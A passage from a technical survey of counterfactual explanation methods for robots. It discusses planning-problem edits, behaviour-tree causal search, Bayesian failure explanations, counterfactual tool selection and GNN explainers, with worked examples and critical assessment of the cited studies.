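The counterfactual that worked for the lowest-cost planner, with the box in front of the red mug instead of the blue one, fails here because the robot could still move the box and take the red mug. The definitions don't include costs, so a high-cost plan using the red mug counts as much as a low-cost one. For a planner that always takes the lowest-cost plan, the existential version is therefore too weak and the universal version too strong. The user needs a change after which every lowest-cost plan uses the blue mug.

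*On Learning Action Costs from Input Plans* (2024) presents a method that searches for action costs under which given plans become optimal. One variant changes an existing cost function as little as possible. In the mug example, it could raise the cost of picking up the red mug until the two plans tied, which is enough to make the blue plan optimal. Another variant requires the given plans to be the only optimal ones, so the cost would have to rise further. Such costs do not exist for every set of plans, so the method makes as many of the plans optimal as it can.

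### How the permitted changes decide the answer

Taking away the red mug left it without a location. Someone might accept this as "had there been no red mug", but a designer might also require every object to be somewhere. Gigante and colleagues add such plausibility constraints to ψ. With this constraint, the robot can always get the red mug to the sink, moving the box first if necessary, unless the mug is already there. The only universal answers left are those in which the blue mug starts in the sink, and under the stricter property there is no answer. The answers to the same user question differ only because of what the designer allows to change.

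Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues addressed the problem of useless answers much earlier, in *Coming Up with Good Excuses* (2010). Their example is a household robot that cannot tidy the kitchen table because the kitchen door is locked. An "excuse" is a change to the initial state, possibly including new objects, that would let the planner find a plan. They rule out changes to any fact that could contribute to the goal. In the mug example, this would exclude putting the blue mug in the sink beforehand.

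Göbelbecker and colleagues also deal with excuses that can themselves be explained further. In one example, a robot in room 0 must reach room 1 behind a locked door, and the key is in room 2 behind a second locked door. "Had the door to room 1 been unlocked" is a correct excuse, but "had the key been in room 0" counts as better, because the robot could then unlock the door itself. The search for better excuses tends to lead to facts that the robot cannot change and that a person may have to change for it. The search can also become circular, as it does here, because the key to the second door is in room 1. Göbelbecker and colleagues then accept every excuse in the circle as equally good.

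Changing the goal or the preconditions gives different answers. In the mug example, an obvious change to the goal is to require the blue mug in the sink. Gigante and colleagues measure the distance between two goals by the number of truth assignments (ways of making each fact true or false) on which they differ. The distance for the obvious change is 2¹³, or 8,192, because 13 facts can vary when the red mug is in the sink and the blue one is not. Most of these assignments describe impossible states, such as the box being in two places. Only 12 describe states the robot can reach without putting the blue mug in the sink, so the smallest change excludes just those 12. The new goal has the same effect as "the blue mug is in the sink" in every state the robot can reach, but it reads as the old goal with a list of twelve exceptions, which makes it a poor explanation.

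When preconditions can be changed, the smallest change can be absurd. The universal version needs only three edits: forbidding the robot to pick up the red mug in the initial state, forbidding it to pick up the box there, and allowing it to place the blue mug in the sink without holding it. Every plan then starts by "placing" a mug that is still on the table. A plausibility constraint could rule this out, but only if someone thinks to add it. Gigante and colleagues leave out changes to effects partly for this reason, since the easiest such change would make the robot's first action achieve the goal.

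### How the distance measure decides it

Suppose every lowest-cost plan must now use the blue mug, a requirement suited to a lowest-cost planner. Removing the red mug would achieve this, and so would moving the box from in front of the blue mug to in front of the red one. Removing the mug changes one fact, while moving the box changes two, because blocks(box, blue) becomes false and blocks(box, red) becomes true. Removing the red mug is therefore the smaller change by number of facts, although it was the box that raised the cost of the blue plan.

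Göbelbecker and colleagues instead compare the sets of changes that excuses make. They reject an excuse only if part of it would have been enough, so they would keep both answers. They also prefer variables with several values to true-or-false facts, mainly to avoid states with an object in two places. If a single variable recorded which mug the box blocks, moving the box would count as one change and tie with removing the red mug. So how an engineer writes the model can affect which explanation a user hears.

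A designer can make the choice deliberately by giving each change a cost. Göbelbecker and colleagues do this to choose among good excuses, and *Why Not?* (2026) does it for mission planning, where an operator wants to know what would make a rejected order schedulable. Accepting more cloud cover has a low cost because the operator only takes on some risk, while adding a ground-station pass has a high cost because it requires coordination with outside operators. The search cannot change parameters outside the operator's control. In the mug example, a low cost for moving the box and a high cost for removing a mug would produce the answer about the box. These costs measure how easily people can make a change, which is useful for someone who wants a different result next time, but they are separate from the costs that led the planner to the red mug. *Why Not?* also notes that its search uses a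 parameterized version of the scheduling problem that may only approximate the full one, so a proposed change must also be checked against the full problem.

### How hard the search is

Gigante and colleagues analyse a yes-or-no form of the problem: is there a counterfactual scenario within a budget of K changes?

| What may change | Existential | Universal |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
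| Goal | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Action preconditions | PSPACE-complete | in NEXP^NP, exact complexity unknown |

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Finding a plan is PSPACE-complete, so five of the six problems are, in this sense, no harder than planning. They are also no easier, because with a budget of zero and a property that is always true, the question reduces to whether P has a plan. The remaining problem lies in a class that allows exponential time, correct guesses, and instant answers to certain logical subproblems. Gigante and colleagues did not prove that it needs all of these.

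Gigante and colleagues conclude that their proposal is practically viable, which seems premature. Their procedure for the initial state tests every state within K changes of the original, which saves memory but not time. The mug model has 121 initial states within two changes, while a model with 200 facts has about 1.3 million within three, and each requires a test about as hard as planning. A good algorithm might avoid most of these tests, but Gigante and colleagues leave efficient algorithms to future work and report no implementation or experiments. Their work defines a smallest change precisely, but it is unknown how long a robot would take to find one.

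Göbelbecker and colleagues similarly proved that finding an excuse is as hard as planning if the number of new objects is limited, and undecidable for one common class of planning problems if there is no limit. Their algorithm narrows the search by working out which facts and values matter for the goal. They report that it finds excuses in reasonable time in practical settings, including problems from their robotics work.

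### What other methods change, and when

*Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning* (Pozanco, Borrajo and Veloso, 2026) surveys methods that alter a planning problem and classifies them by what they change, why, when and how. Many of these methods were not designed for explanation, but explanations could use the changes they find.

| Element changed | Purposes in the survey | Example with the mugs |
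|---|---|---|
| Facts and objects | To see what plans would exist with more or fewer objects | There is a third mug |
| Actions | To make a problem solvable, to make a given plan optimal, or to restrict what an agent can do | Picking up the red mug costs more |
| Initial state | To explain why there is no plan, or to find facts that would allow a better one | The box is somewhere else |
| Goal | To settle for something achievable or cheaper when circumstances change | A mug beside the sink is good enough |

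A system can look for changes before the robot acts or while it is acting. Work on "planning opportunities" does both, first identifying facts that the robot cannot change but that would allow a better plan if they changed, then monitoring those facts during execution. In one example, a truck is at an isolated location, and a new road to it would shorten the deliveries. A record of these facts would also provide counterfactuals, for example that the truck would have had a shorter route if the road had been open. Goals often change during execution. One method generates new goals when a plan runs into trouble, and weighs their distance from the original goal, their fit with the actions already taken, and the cost of reaching them.

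Pozanco and colleagues found very few systems that combine even two kinds of change, and most methods cannot compare a new action with a different goal, for example. They also found no planning work that modifies actions specifically to allow lower-cost plans. Whether a user today gets an explanation about the table, the goal or the robot's abilities therefore depends on which method is installed. The relation C in the work of Gigante and colleagues could in principle permit all of these changes at once, but then moving an object and altering one truth assignment in the goal would each count as one step, and there is no obvious reason to treat them as equal.

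### Changing the policy instead of the problem

If the robot runs a learned policy, there may be no planning problem to edit. In *Generating Explainable Counterfactual Policies through Temporal Logic Queries*, Lequen, Legrand-Lixon and Saulières (2026) still use temporal logic but change the policy instead. The user states a preference, such as ◇on(blue, sink), and the method looks for policies that satisfy it while choosing different actions from the original policy in as few states as possible.

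The method accepts safety formulas, such as "the robot never touches the box", and co-safety formulas, such as "the blue mug reaches the sink". Any violation of a safety formula becomes certain at a definite moment, as does any satisfaction of a co-safety formula. The software translates each formula into an automaton that gives a reward of −1 when a safety formula is violated or +1 when a co-safety formula is satisfied. A separate reward gives +1 for each action that agrees with the original policy and −c for each that does not, with c = 5 in the experiments. A version of Q-learning, which learns the value of actions by trial and error, then searches for policies that trade off these rewards in different ways. It keeps each policy unless another is at least as good on every reward and better on at least one.

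For the mugs, suppose the original policy picks up the red mug whenever it is free, puts a held mug in the sink and puts a held box aside. The task ends when a mug is in the sink. Ignoring the discount on later rewards, the two candidate policies score as follows:

```

agreement            blue mug in sink
red:   pick red, place red                 1 + 1          =  2          0
blue:  pick box, place box,
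       pick blue, place blue               −5 + 1 − 5 + 1 = −8          1
```

Neither policy is better on both measures, so the user sees both. The user also sees the two places where the blue policy differs from the original. It picks up the box at the start, and later picks up the blue mug although the red one is free. The learned policies only approximate the defined ones, because the score counts disagreements along the path the robot takes, while the definition counts them over all states.

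Lequen and colleagues tested the method on simulated grids, with no robot arm. On four maps of 54 to 130 states, an agent walks to a goal past cliffs, and the user can ask it to collect a treasure or stay away from the edge. On one map, the method returned four policies: the original, one for each preference and one for both. On another, the treasure was next to a cliff and the method returned no policy that satisfied both preferences, which shows the user that the preferences conflict.

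The other test, which is closer to a robot's work, has a waiter serve two tables and clear them once they are dirty, in a model with 576 states. The original policy waits until both tables are dirty before clearing either, and takes 27 steps. When the user asked that the two tables never be dirty at the same time, the method took about 10 seconds to learn a policy that clears the right table before serving the left one. This policy finishes two steps earlier, so the user's alternative was better than the original, as with some of the foils in the previous section.

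In three of the four cliff experiments, the method also converged in fewer training steps than ordinary Q-learning started from scratch. This comparison is rough, because one measure covers a whole collection of policies and the other is the reward of a single policy. Both environments are small and deterministic, and Lequen and colleagues did not test whether the policies helped anyone understand the original. The method also needs the complete policy, because a single recorded plan has no instructions for the states the robot reaches after departing from it.

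A bigger limitation for explanation is that the method has no access to the reward that shaped the original policy. The −8 in the mug example measures only how often the blue policy disagrees with the original, so it would be the same whether the original had learned to avoid extra work or to prefer red mugs. Lequen and colleagues suggest that comparing the policies helps reveal the reasons for the agent's decisions, but they acknowledge that agreement with the policy is only a proxy for its objective, and propose estimating the reward from the robot's behaviour in future work.

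## Searching a causal model of the robot's decisions

An engineer may not have access to the reward behind a learned policy, but a behaviour tree is a program that the engineer can run again with one value changed. Choosing which value to change is hard because a tree may read dozens, and most are irrelevant to a given action. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions*, by Love, Andriella and Alenyà, presents a method that turns the tree into a causal model and searches that model for changes that would have produced the foil.

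### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph has an arrow from each variable in a model to every variable that depends on it directly. In the earlier model of the mug choice, arrows run from Blocked to CostRed and CostBlue, and from both costs to Target. The two costs are the parents of Target. Its ancestors include its parents and their parents, so Blocked is also an ancestor.

An intervention, written Do(X = x), overrides the equation for X, which in the graph means removing the arrows into X. This is different from learning that X equals x. Someone who learns that CostBlue is 2 can infer that the box is not blocking the blue mug. Do(CostBlue = 2) lowers the cost but leaves the box where it is, as if moving the box took no effort. Intervening on a variable can affect only what is downstream of it, so a search for the causes of a decision can be limited to the decision's ancestors.

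### From a behaviour tree to a causal graph

While the robot runs, Love and colleagues' software records every change to a state variable. The software also records the result of each node of the tree every time the node runs, along with any action the node selected. Each execution of a node is one time step.

The causal model covers a single "tick", which is a signal that starts at the root of the tree and passes down through it. Each node of the tree contributes two or three variables:

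- E, whether the node ran
- r, its result, which is success, failure, running, or "invalid" if it did not run
- d, for action nodes only, the action it selected, or no action if it did not run

Many of the arrows follow from the shape of the tree. The leftmost child of a node runs whenever its parent does. Any other child runs only if the sibling to its left succeeds (under a sequence) or fails (under a fallback). The result of a sequence or fallback depends on the results of its children.

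The shape of the tree contains no information about the world, so an engineer has to supply it. For each condition or action, the engineer lists the state variables it reads, those it can change and the actions it can select. A separate causal model describes how the state variables affect each other. The engineer does not have to write down how an action node makes its decision, because the software can run the node's code on different inputs. This helps keep the explanations faithful, since the search tests the robot's actual decision rule rather than an approximation of it.

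A node may read a variable and then change it, which would create a loop in the graph. To avoid this, the model has a separate copy of the variable for each stage of the tick.

When a user asks about a past decision, the software loads the recorded starting values and replays the changes up to that moment. The final values of each tick become the starting values of the next. The search then works as follows:

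1. Keep only the queried variable and its ancestors.
2. For each ancestor, try every value it did not have, and recalculate the model.
3. Keep the change if the queried variable takes the value in the foil.
4. If no single change works, try all pairs of changes, then all triples, up to a set limit.
5. Return every working change of the smallest size found.

Each answer gives the variable's actual value as the reason and pairs it with the changed value. Every counterfactual is valid within the model, because the search has already tried it.

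### Why a2 instead of a3?

Love and colleagues illustrate the search with a small tree that has two actions and four true-or-false state variables:

```
fallback
    sequence
        L0    condition, succeeds if Xa is true
        L1    action, can change Xb
    L2        action, selects a2 if Xd is true and a3 otherwise

state model     Xc = Xa and Xb
                Xd = not Xb
at the start    Xa = false, Xb = false
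```

L0 fails because Xa is false. The sequence then fails without running L1, and the fallback moves on to L2. Since Xb is false, Xd is true, and L2 selects a2.

Suppose a user asks "why a2 instead of a3?". L1 can change Xb, so the model has one copy of Xb from before L1's turn and another from after it. L1 did not run, so the second copy simply takes its value from the first. The relevant part of the graph is a chain:

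```
Xb before L1  →  Xb after L1  →  Xd  →  L2's decision
```

Changing any of the first three variables switches the decision to a3, so the search returns three answers:

- Xb was false before L1's turn. Had it been true, L2 would have selected a3.
- Xb was false after L1's turn. Had it been true, L2 would have selected a3.
- Xd was true. Had it been false, L2 would have selected a3.

The variable for whether L2 runs is also an ancestor of L2's decision, but preventing L2 from running would produce no action rather than the foil.

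Love and colleagues describe such a set as maximally diverse because it contains every working change of the smallest size. In this case the three answers differ little, since they describe one cause at three points along the same chain. Xd is closest to the decision, and Xb is further back. Someone who hears only about Xd can get to Xb by asking the follow-up question "why was Xd true?" Follow-up questions can also go back to earlier ticks.

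The question "why was Xc false?" needs a wider search. Xc is true only if Xa and Xb are both true. Both were false, so changing just one of them would not make Xc true. The search then tries changing pairs of variables and returns the answer that Xa and Xb were both false.

The method also gives a faithful answer for the mug-fetching tree, which tries the red mug first, if the model has separate variables for whether the box blocks each mug. The answer to "why did the blue branch not run?" is then that nothing was blocking the red mug. The box in front of the blue mug is not mentioned, because the tree never checked whether that mug was blocked. If the engineer had instead used a single variable, Blocked, with the values red, blue and neither, the search would find that Do(Blocked = red) makes the blue branch run, and would report the actual value, "the box was blocking the blue mug", as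 the reason. The counterfactual is valid, but the reason is the same plausible, unfaithful sentence that the separate text generator produced in the first section.

### What the search costs and assumes

With N ancestors and R alternative values for each, the number of changes of size D is

C(N, D) × R^D

where C(N, D) is the number of ways to choose D variables out of N. Each change may require recalculating nearly the whole model. With 176 ancestors and four alternatives each, there are 704 single changes, 246,400 pairs and about 57 million triples. The method is practical only because it usually stops early. The number of variables in the model grows at most in proportion to the number of tree nodes times the number of state variables.

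The search assumes that the tree and the world are deterministic, because the software reruns the nodes and needs the same result each time. Continuous variables must be divided into a limited number of values, so a threshold in an answer is only as exact as those divisions. The engineer's domain knowledge must also be correct. If the arrow from Xb to Xd were missing in the example, two of the three answers would disappear. The user would still be told, correctly, that Xd was true, but could not find out why, and nothing in the answer would show that something was missing. An engineer who doesn't know what a node reads or changes can connect it to every state variable, but this makes the search much larger.

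### Tests in simulation and against a language model

To test the method, Love and colleagues ran a tree from a default starting state, altered one variable and ran it again. If the two runs differed, the software generated a query about why the altered run departed from the default at the first difference. The method passed if the altered variable was among its answers.

The first experiment used 450 randomly generated combinations of tree and state model, with two to eight leaves and four to twelve state variables. Behaviour differed in 687 of 1,800 comparisons, and the search recovered the altered variable in all of them, taking 0.03 seconds on average and 0.38 at most. The second experiment simulated a social robot that shows people a sequence of symbols and asks them to repeat it. The tree had 33 nodes, the state had 26 variables, and the causal model had 177 variables and 406 arrows.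 The altered variable was a trait of the simulated user, such as memory or frustration. Behaviour differed in 196 of 200 comparisons, and the search again recovered the variable every time, taking 0.52 seconds on average and 1.3 at most.

These perfect scores are unsurprising. The altered run differs from the default in one variable, so restoring that variable should restore the default behaviour, and a complete search of a correct model will try that. The test can reveal programming errors but not the effect of wrong domain knowledge, because the causal model of the user followed the same rules as the simulation. The search also returns too many answers for users, with an average of 9.7 per question and up to 37 in the second experiment. Love and colleagues acknowledge that it needs further filters, and they have not yet tested the explanations with people.

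They then gave the same 200 comparisons to two language models, phi4 with 14 billion parameters and a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion. The prompt described the task, the tree and the state model, and included the raw record of the run and examples of correct explanations. They used two versions of the prompt, one to get a single reason and the other to get several reasons with their counterfactuals.

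| Method | Recovered the altered variable | Runs with an invented variable | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi4, one reason | 6% | 188 of 190 | 2.3 s |
| phi4, several reasons | 20% | 161 of 195 | 4.3 s |
| DeepSeek-R1, one reason | 45% | 8 of 195 | 14.3 s |
| DeepSeek-R1, several reasons | 53% | 31 of 179 | 23.8 s |
| Causal search | 100% | none | 0.5 s |

Some invented variables had names close to those in the causal model, such as "UserEngagementLevel" for "UserEngagement", while others, such as "SequenceEffectiveness", matched nothing in it. The recovery rate understates accuracy on the prompt that asked for one reason, because a question often has several correct answers and the language model could give one that was not the altered variable. When any variable that the causal search had also found counted as correct, DeepSeek-R1 was right 59% of the time with that prompt.

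Love and colleagues conclude that language models should not be used to identify the reasons. The experiment supports this for two fairly small models given everything in a single prompt, and they concede that dividing the work among several model calls might do better. They expect the same problems to persist, but that is a hypothesis, and stronger models could well narrow the gap. A language model would still have to reconstruct from text what the search gets by running the tree's own code, so there seems to be little reason to prefer it for this step when the code is available. It seems better suited to turning a user's question into a formal query or shortening a list of 37 answers.

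### Explaining a fallen cube

Determinism is probably the method's biggest limitation, as Love and colleagues point out. A real gripper may put a cube down slightly off target, so the same command can succeed once and fail the next time. A causal Bayesian network can represent this uncertainty. It keeps the causal graph but replaces each function with a table that gives the probability of each value of a variable for every combination of its parents' values.

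Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro (2022), in *Why did I fail?*, learned such a network for a robot that stacks one 5-centimetre cube on another. Their method explains why an action failed, not why the robot chose it. They simulated 20,000 drops with random horizontal offsets, drop heights and cube colours, and an algorithm inferred the network's arrows from the results. It found that the offsets and height affect whether the cube stays on, but the colours do not. Because these values were random, no hidden common cause could explain their connection to the outcome. In a second task, where the robot drops balls into containers, the algorithm could not determine the direction of four arrows, so the researchers set them by hand.

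After a failure, the software looks up the predicted chance of success for the offsets and height of the failed attempt. It then tries nearby values, starting with those that need the fewest changes, and stops at the first combination with a predicted chance above 0.8. In one example, the robot dropped the cube from 5 centimetres with a sideways offset of 1.5 centimetres, and the predicted chance was 0.58. Releasing the cube one interval lower raises the chance to 0.91, so the software explains that the robot released it from too high. Moving the cube one interval closer to the centre would also have raised the chance above 0.8. The software reports only the height because it tries that change first, whereas the behaviour-tree search would return both answers.

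The network was trained without data from real robots. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro compared its predictions with 180 real stacking attempts on each of two robots, and obtained scores of 71% and 69% for how closely the predicted and observed success rates agreed. The largest differences were at greater drop heights, where the real cubes began to fall off at around 2 or 3.5 centimetres, lower than predicted. The lower interval in the example above runs from 3.2 to 4.5 centimetres, so although the change is a valid counterfactual in the learned model, it might not have kept a real cube from falling.

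### Holding chance fixed

In *Towards a Causal Probabilistic Framework for Prediction, Action-Selection & Explanations*, Cannizzaro, Routley and Kunze (2023) argue that contrastive explanations from such a search may differ from counterfactual ones when chance has enough influence on the outcome. Their criticism, which would apply even to a perfect network of this kind, is aimed at *A Causal-based Approach to Explain, Predict and Prevent Failures in Robotic Tasks* (2022), a follow-up by the same two researchers.

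For example, suppose a cube stays on the tower if it lands within 1 centimetre of the centre. The robot aims 1 centimetre to the right, and its arm then adds an unobserved error, also to the right:

```
arm error             0 cm     1 cm     3 cm     chance of staying
probability           0.8      0.1      0.1

aim 1 cm right        stays    falls    falls    0.8
aim at the centre     stays    stays    falls    0.9
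```

After the cube falls, a contrastive search with a threshold of 0.85 finds that aiming at the centre has a 0.9 chance of success. The resulting explanation is that the robot aimed too far to the right.

However, the fall is evidence about the arm's error. If the error had been zero, the cube would have stayed, so the error must have been 1 or 3 centimetres, and the two are equally likely. If the arm had aimed at the centre with the same error, the cube would have stayed with an error of 1 centimetre and fallen with an error of 3. The chance that aiming at the centre would have kept this cube from falling is therefore 0.5, not 0.9. If a camera shows that the cube landed 4 centimetres to the right, the error was 3 centimetres and the chance drops to zero. The right explanation is then the arm's error, since without it the cube would have stayed.

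Cannizzaro (2025), in *Causal Artificial Intelligence for Robust Robot Reasoning under Uncertainty*, uses the standard procedure for such calculations, which has three steps. "Abduction" works out what the chance factors probably were, given what happened. "Action" makes the hypothetical change. "Prediction" runs the model again with the same chance factors. The procedure requires a structural causal model whose equations each have a separate chance factor u as an extra input:

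v = f(parents of v, u)

A causal Bayesian network merges f and u into one table of probabilities, so there is no u to hold fixed.

The counterfactual answer explains what happened better, but it can be bad advice. If the error was 3 centimetres, aiming 2 centimetres to the left would certainly have saved the cube. As a general policy, it would succeed only 20% of the time. The 0.8 and 0.9 are more useful to someone who wants to know how to place the next cube.

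Those numbers are also the ones to use when explaining a choice. The robot selects a position before the arm makes its error, so the error can't be a reason for that choice. Chance factors matter for the choice only if the decision involves chance, for example if a planner breaks ties at random. Without the box, the red and blue plans both cost 2, and the robot might have taken either mug. If the planner's log contains the random number it would have used, rerunning the planner with that number will show which one. Otherwise, we can say only that the two mugs were equally likely.

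In Cannizzaro and colleagues' framework, the robot selects positions by predicted stability. A physics simulator inside the causal model estimates how likely the tower is to stand for each of many candidate positions, allowing for errors in sensing and movement. The robot keeps the positions above a threshold and places the block at their mean. Because the simulator runs at the time of the decision, different blocks don't require retraining, as they would with the learned network. An explanation has to reflect this selection rule accurately. "This was the most stable position" may be false, because the mean position need not have the highest estimated chance of standing.

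The 2023 paper only proposed the explanations, and Cannizzaro later implemented several versions. One looks for the single variable whose change would most probably have altered the outcome. If a tower falls with a block 4 centimetres off centre in one direction and 2 in the other, this version attributes the fall entirely to the larger offset. If both offsets are 4 centimetres, it identifies neither as the cause, because the other would still topple the tower if only one were corrected. A second version also tests changing both offsets together and correctly identifies the pair. The behaviour-tree search similarly moves on to pairs when single changes fail.

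Cannizzaro also outlines an answer to "why action A instead of B?", which compares how close the tower's centre of mass would be to its ideal position after each action. This measure was added for explanation, while the robot chooses actions by predicted stability, so the answer could cite an advantage of A that played no part in the choice. The evidence for the whole approach is still slight. The thesis contains qualitative results and a hardware demonstration, but no full results for the versions with placement error, and a planned study with human participants did not take place.

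### When the test becomes the selection rule

All the methods so far search for an explanation after the robot has acted. In *Creative Robot Tool Use by Counterfactual Reasoning* (Akbulut, Satheesh and colleagues, 2026), the robot instead changes the features of a tool beforehand and uses the results to choose a tool. The system, ToolAnalogy, starts from a task that the robot can already do with one tool, such as pulling a puck within reach with a toy hockey stick. When the stick is missing, the robot has to choose a substitute from objects such as crowbars, canes, a selfie stick and a curtain hanger.

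The system asks a vision-language model which features of the stick might determine success, and keeps the six that come up most often over ten runs. A shape editor produces versions of the stick with one feature changed, for example a shorter shaft or a different angle between shaft and blade. A simulated robot tries the task with each version. For pulling, the length and diameter of the shaft, the length and angle of the blade, and the mass had strong effects, while the thickness and width of the blade made almost no difference. The system then tries combinations of the features that mattered and records the range of values that work.

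To judge a new object, the system reshapes its model of the stick to match a depth-camera image of the object as closely as possible, then reads the features from the reshaped model. To estimate mass, the robot lifts the object and measures the load on its joints. The object passes if its values fall within the working ranges.

These experiments are interventions, not counterfactuals in the strict sense of the previous section, because they don't reconstruct the chance factors of any past event. That is no drawback for explaining a choice. If the robot rejects an iron crowbar because its mass is above the working range, the explanation "it was too heavy" is also the rule that excluded it, so nobody has to infer the reason afterwards. The same simulations show that a lighter tool of the same shape could have passed.

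The explanation does not always fully match the rule, however. For hollow objects, such as a table that a four-legged robot might step onto to reach a shelf, the reshaping step can get the height wrong, so the system uses a vision-language model to check whether the object falls within the range. The range is still part of the rule, but the result now depends on the model's answer, and how the model reaches that answer is unknown.

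A faithful explanation can also be wrong about the object. If the system measures a stick as too short and rejects it, "it was too short" is the real reason for the rejection, even if the stick was long enough. Akbulut and colleagues found that shape-matching errors lowered classification accuracy by about 5 to 6 percentage points on the pulling and scooping tasks.

Other errors come from features that never enter the rule. The vision-language model missed about 4% of the relevant features, and the editor could not carry out about 14% of the proposed changes. The rule also omits friction, because the robot cannot reliably estimate it without handling the object further. The recorded ranges therefore cannot explain why a tool slips. In real trials, a toy shoe and a metal spoon behaved differently than in simulation because the shoe deformed and the spoon's weight was unevenly distributed.

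These errors affect how often the rule picks a good tool. Akbulut and colleagues asked each method to pick as many tools as there were suitable ones. ToolAnalogy found 90% of the suitable tools for pulling, 66.7% for reaching a shelf and 40% for scooping sweets from a bowl. GPT-5.2, which chose from a picture of the objects, found 20%, 0% and 0%. CoTDet, a vision model that predicts what objects are good for, matched ToolAnalogy on the shelf task. So even when the explanation matches the rule, it may accurately describe a poor choice, as with the scooping tools.

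The ranges also answer only some contrastive questions. They explain why the robot took a cane instead of the crowbar if the crowbar was too heavy. But if a cane and a selfie stick both fall within the ranges, the ranges don't explain why the robot chose one over the other.

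## Explaining learned policies that select objects

A policy that scores every object always ranks one highest, so it would settle the choice between the cane and the selfie stick. But the scores come from a trained network and don't by themselves show why that object scored highest. To find the reason, some researchers remove information from the network's input and keep what is enough to produce the same choice, while others alter the input until the choice changes. The two methods can give different explanations of the same choice, and only the second produces a counterfactual.

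### A network that scores objects and goals

An early example of the first approach comes from Lin, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient and Interpretable Robot Manipulation with Graph Neural Networks*. They trained a policy for a robot arm that stacks blocks and packs them into boxes. The policy receives the scene as a graph, with one node for each object and one for each goal, meaning a place where an object should end up. Every node connects to every other, and each has five features:

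```
type       cover, block, goal for a block, or goal for a cover (0 to 3)
x, y, z    position relative to the robot (z is the height)
filled     1 for a filled goal or an object already in a goal, otherwise 0
```

A graph neural network (GNN) processes these features in layers. Each layer updates a node from its own values and those of its neighbours. The same learned rule applies to every node, so the network can handle any number of objects. The last layer gives each of the K objects a value v, and a function called softmax turns the values into probabilities:

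p(object j) = exp(v_j) / Σ exp(v_k), summed over all K objects

The robot chooses the object and the goal with the highest probabilities and passes both to a ready-made pick-and-place routine. A hand-written program provided the network's 20 training demonstrations, each with three or four blocks. The network still scored between 0.85 and 1.0 on stacks of nine, depending on the type of GNN.

To explain a choice, Lin and colleagues modified GNNExplainer, a 2019 method that finds the parts of a graph that matter most to a GNN's output. The original explains a prediction about a single node. The policy instead outputs probabilities over all the nodes, so the modified version keeps every node and removes only connections and features. It searches for a smaller set of connections and a mask over the features that maximize the mutual information

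MI(Y, Y_S) = H(Y) − H(Y | Y_S)

Here Y is the policy's output for the full graph, Y_S is its output for the reduced one, and H measures uncertainty. Because H(Y) is fixed, the search minimizes the uncertainty about Y that remains once Y_S is known. The search can keep only a limited number of connections and features. The result might be that the robot picked a block because of its relation to three particular neighbours, and that height was the most important feature.

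Lin and colleagues used the method to investigate why a policy trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward) did worse than the one trained on demonstrations. They compared each policy's most important features over 100 decisions in a task with five blocks. The reinforcement-learning policy relied almost entirely on height, while the demonstration-trained policy also used whether a goal was unfilled. This diagnosis is sensible because the task is to move the highest block to the lowest unfilled goal, and height alone does not show which goals are unfilled.

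They also compared four types of GNN on a task with three stacks of three blocks. The last column gives the success of policies trained on the usual 20 demonstrations:

| Type of GNN | Top features after 5 demonstrations | Top features after 15,000 | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | height, unfilled | height, unfilled | 1.00 |
| GraphSage | height, unfilled | height, unfilled | 0.99 |
| GCN | height, height | height, unfilled | 0.88 |
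| Gated | y position, height | y position, height | 0.60 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that the gated network overfits, because a rule based on position can work for a single stack but not for several stacks side by side. They may be right about the rule, but the network had the same top features after training on 3,000 times as many demonstrations, so its reliance on those features looks more like a tendency of the architecture than an effect of a small dataset.

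Both comparisons show which features were associated with good performance, but neither changed the "filled" feature to see whether the policy's choice would change. An accident on the real robot came closer to such a test. When the robot packed blocks into a bucket, the bucket hid the goals from the camera, so the software got the "filled" values wrong and the policy always chose the lowest goal. This is roughly what one would expect if the policy uses that feature to skip goals that already contain a block.

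### Enough to keep the choice, or enough to change it

Suppose a network scores the red and blue mugs by colour and by whether anything blocks them. As before, the red mug is free and the box blocks the blue one:

```
score = 3 × red + 2 × free

                      red mug      blue mug     choice and probability
full input            3 + 2 = 5    0 + 0 = 0    red mug, 0.99
colour only           3            0            red mug, 0.95
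"free" only           2            0            red mug, 0.88
```

Colour is enough to preserve the choice. An explainer limited to one feature would return colour, because that keeps the output closest to the original. A user who hears "because it is red" could easily conclude that the robot would have left the mug alone if it had been another colour. That would be wrong:

```
                                   first mug    second mug    choice
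paint the red mug blue             2            0             same mug
move the box to the red mug        3            2             same mug
do both                            0            2             other mug
```

Neither change alters the choice by itself, so a counterfactual has to include both. By contrast, if a policy takes the mug only when it is both red and free, and otherwise picks up the box, changing either feature alters the choice, but neither feature alone preserves it.

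In the formula that Lin and colleagues give, removing a feature also means setting it to 0, which is an ordinary value. For "filled", 0 means that a goal is empty. At the start of a task, when every goal is empty, masking this feature changes nothing. The explainer can therefore drop it, even if the policy would avoid a filled goal.

Later work measures the two properties separately. Kailas, Jain and Ravichandar (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination*, tested GNNExplainer and two other methods on simulated teams of three to five robots that navigate and search. In these graphs, the nodes are robots and the connections are messages between them. If F is the policy, G the full graph and G_S the explanation, the measures are:

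```
sufficiency    |F(G) − F(G_S)|               small if the explanation alone

gives the same output
necessity      |F(G) − F(G without G_S)|     large if the output changes

when the explanation is removed
```

GNNExplainer had the best balance of the two on the unmodified policies. On a separate measure of faithfulness, it was about level with the network's attention weights, which did slightly better in five of nine configurations. Kailas and colleagues then trained the policies to concentrate their attention on fewer teammates. This made the attention weights the best explanation on both counts, with little or no loss of performance in most cases, but had mixed effects on GNNExplainer. Even the necessity measure falls short of a counterfactual, because it removes the whole explanation at once and records any shift in the output, so the user still doesn't know which smaller change would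 have led to the foil.

### Editing the picture

An image-based controller has no list of features to edit, and changing pixels freely tends to produce noise that fools the network but means nothing to a person. Smith and Ramamoorthy (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanation and Causal Inference In Service of Robustness in Robot Control*, therefore trained a second network to make small, realistic edits. On their PR2 robot, the left hand moves from object to object until it reaches a red cube, but it cannot cross a gap wider than a set distance. When the hand gets stuck, the generator produces a version of the camera image in which it would have reached the cube. Training minimizes a weighted sum:

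loss = 0.8 × (size of the edit) + 0.1 × (lack of realism) + 0.1 × (distance from the desired outcome)

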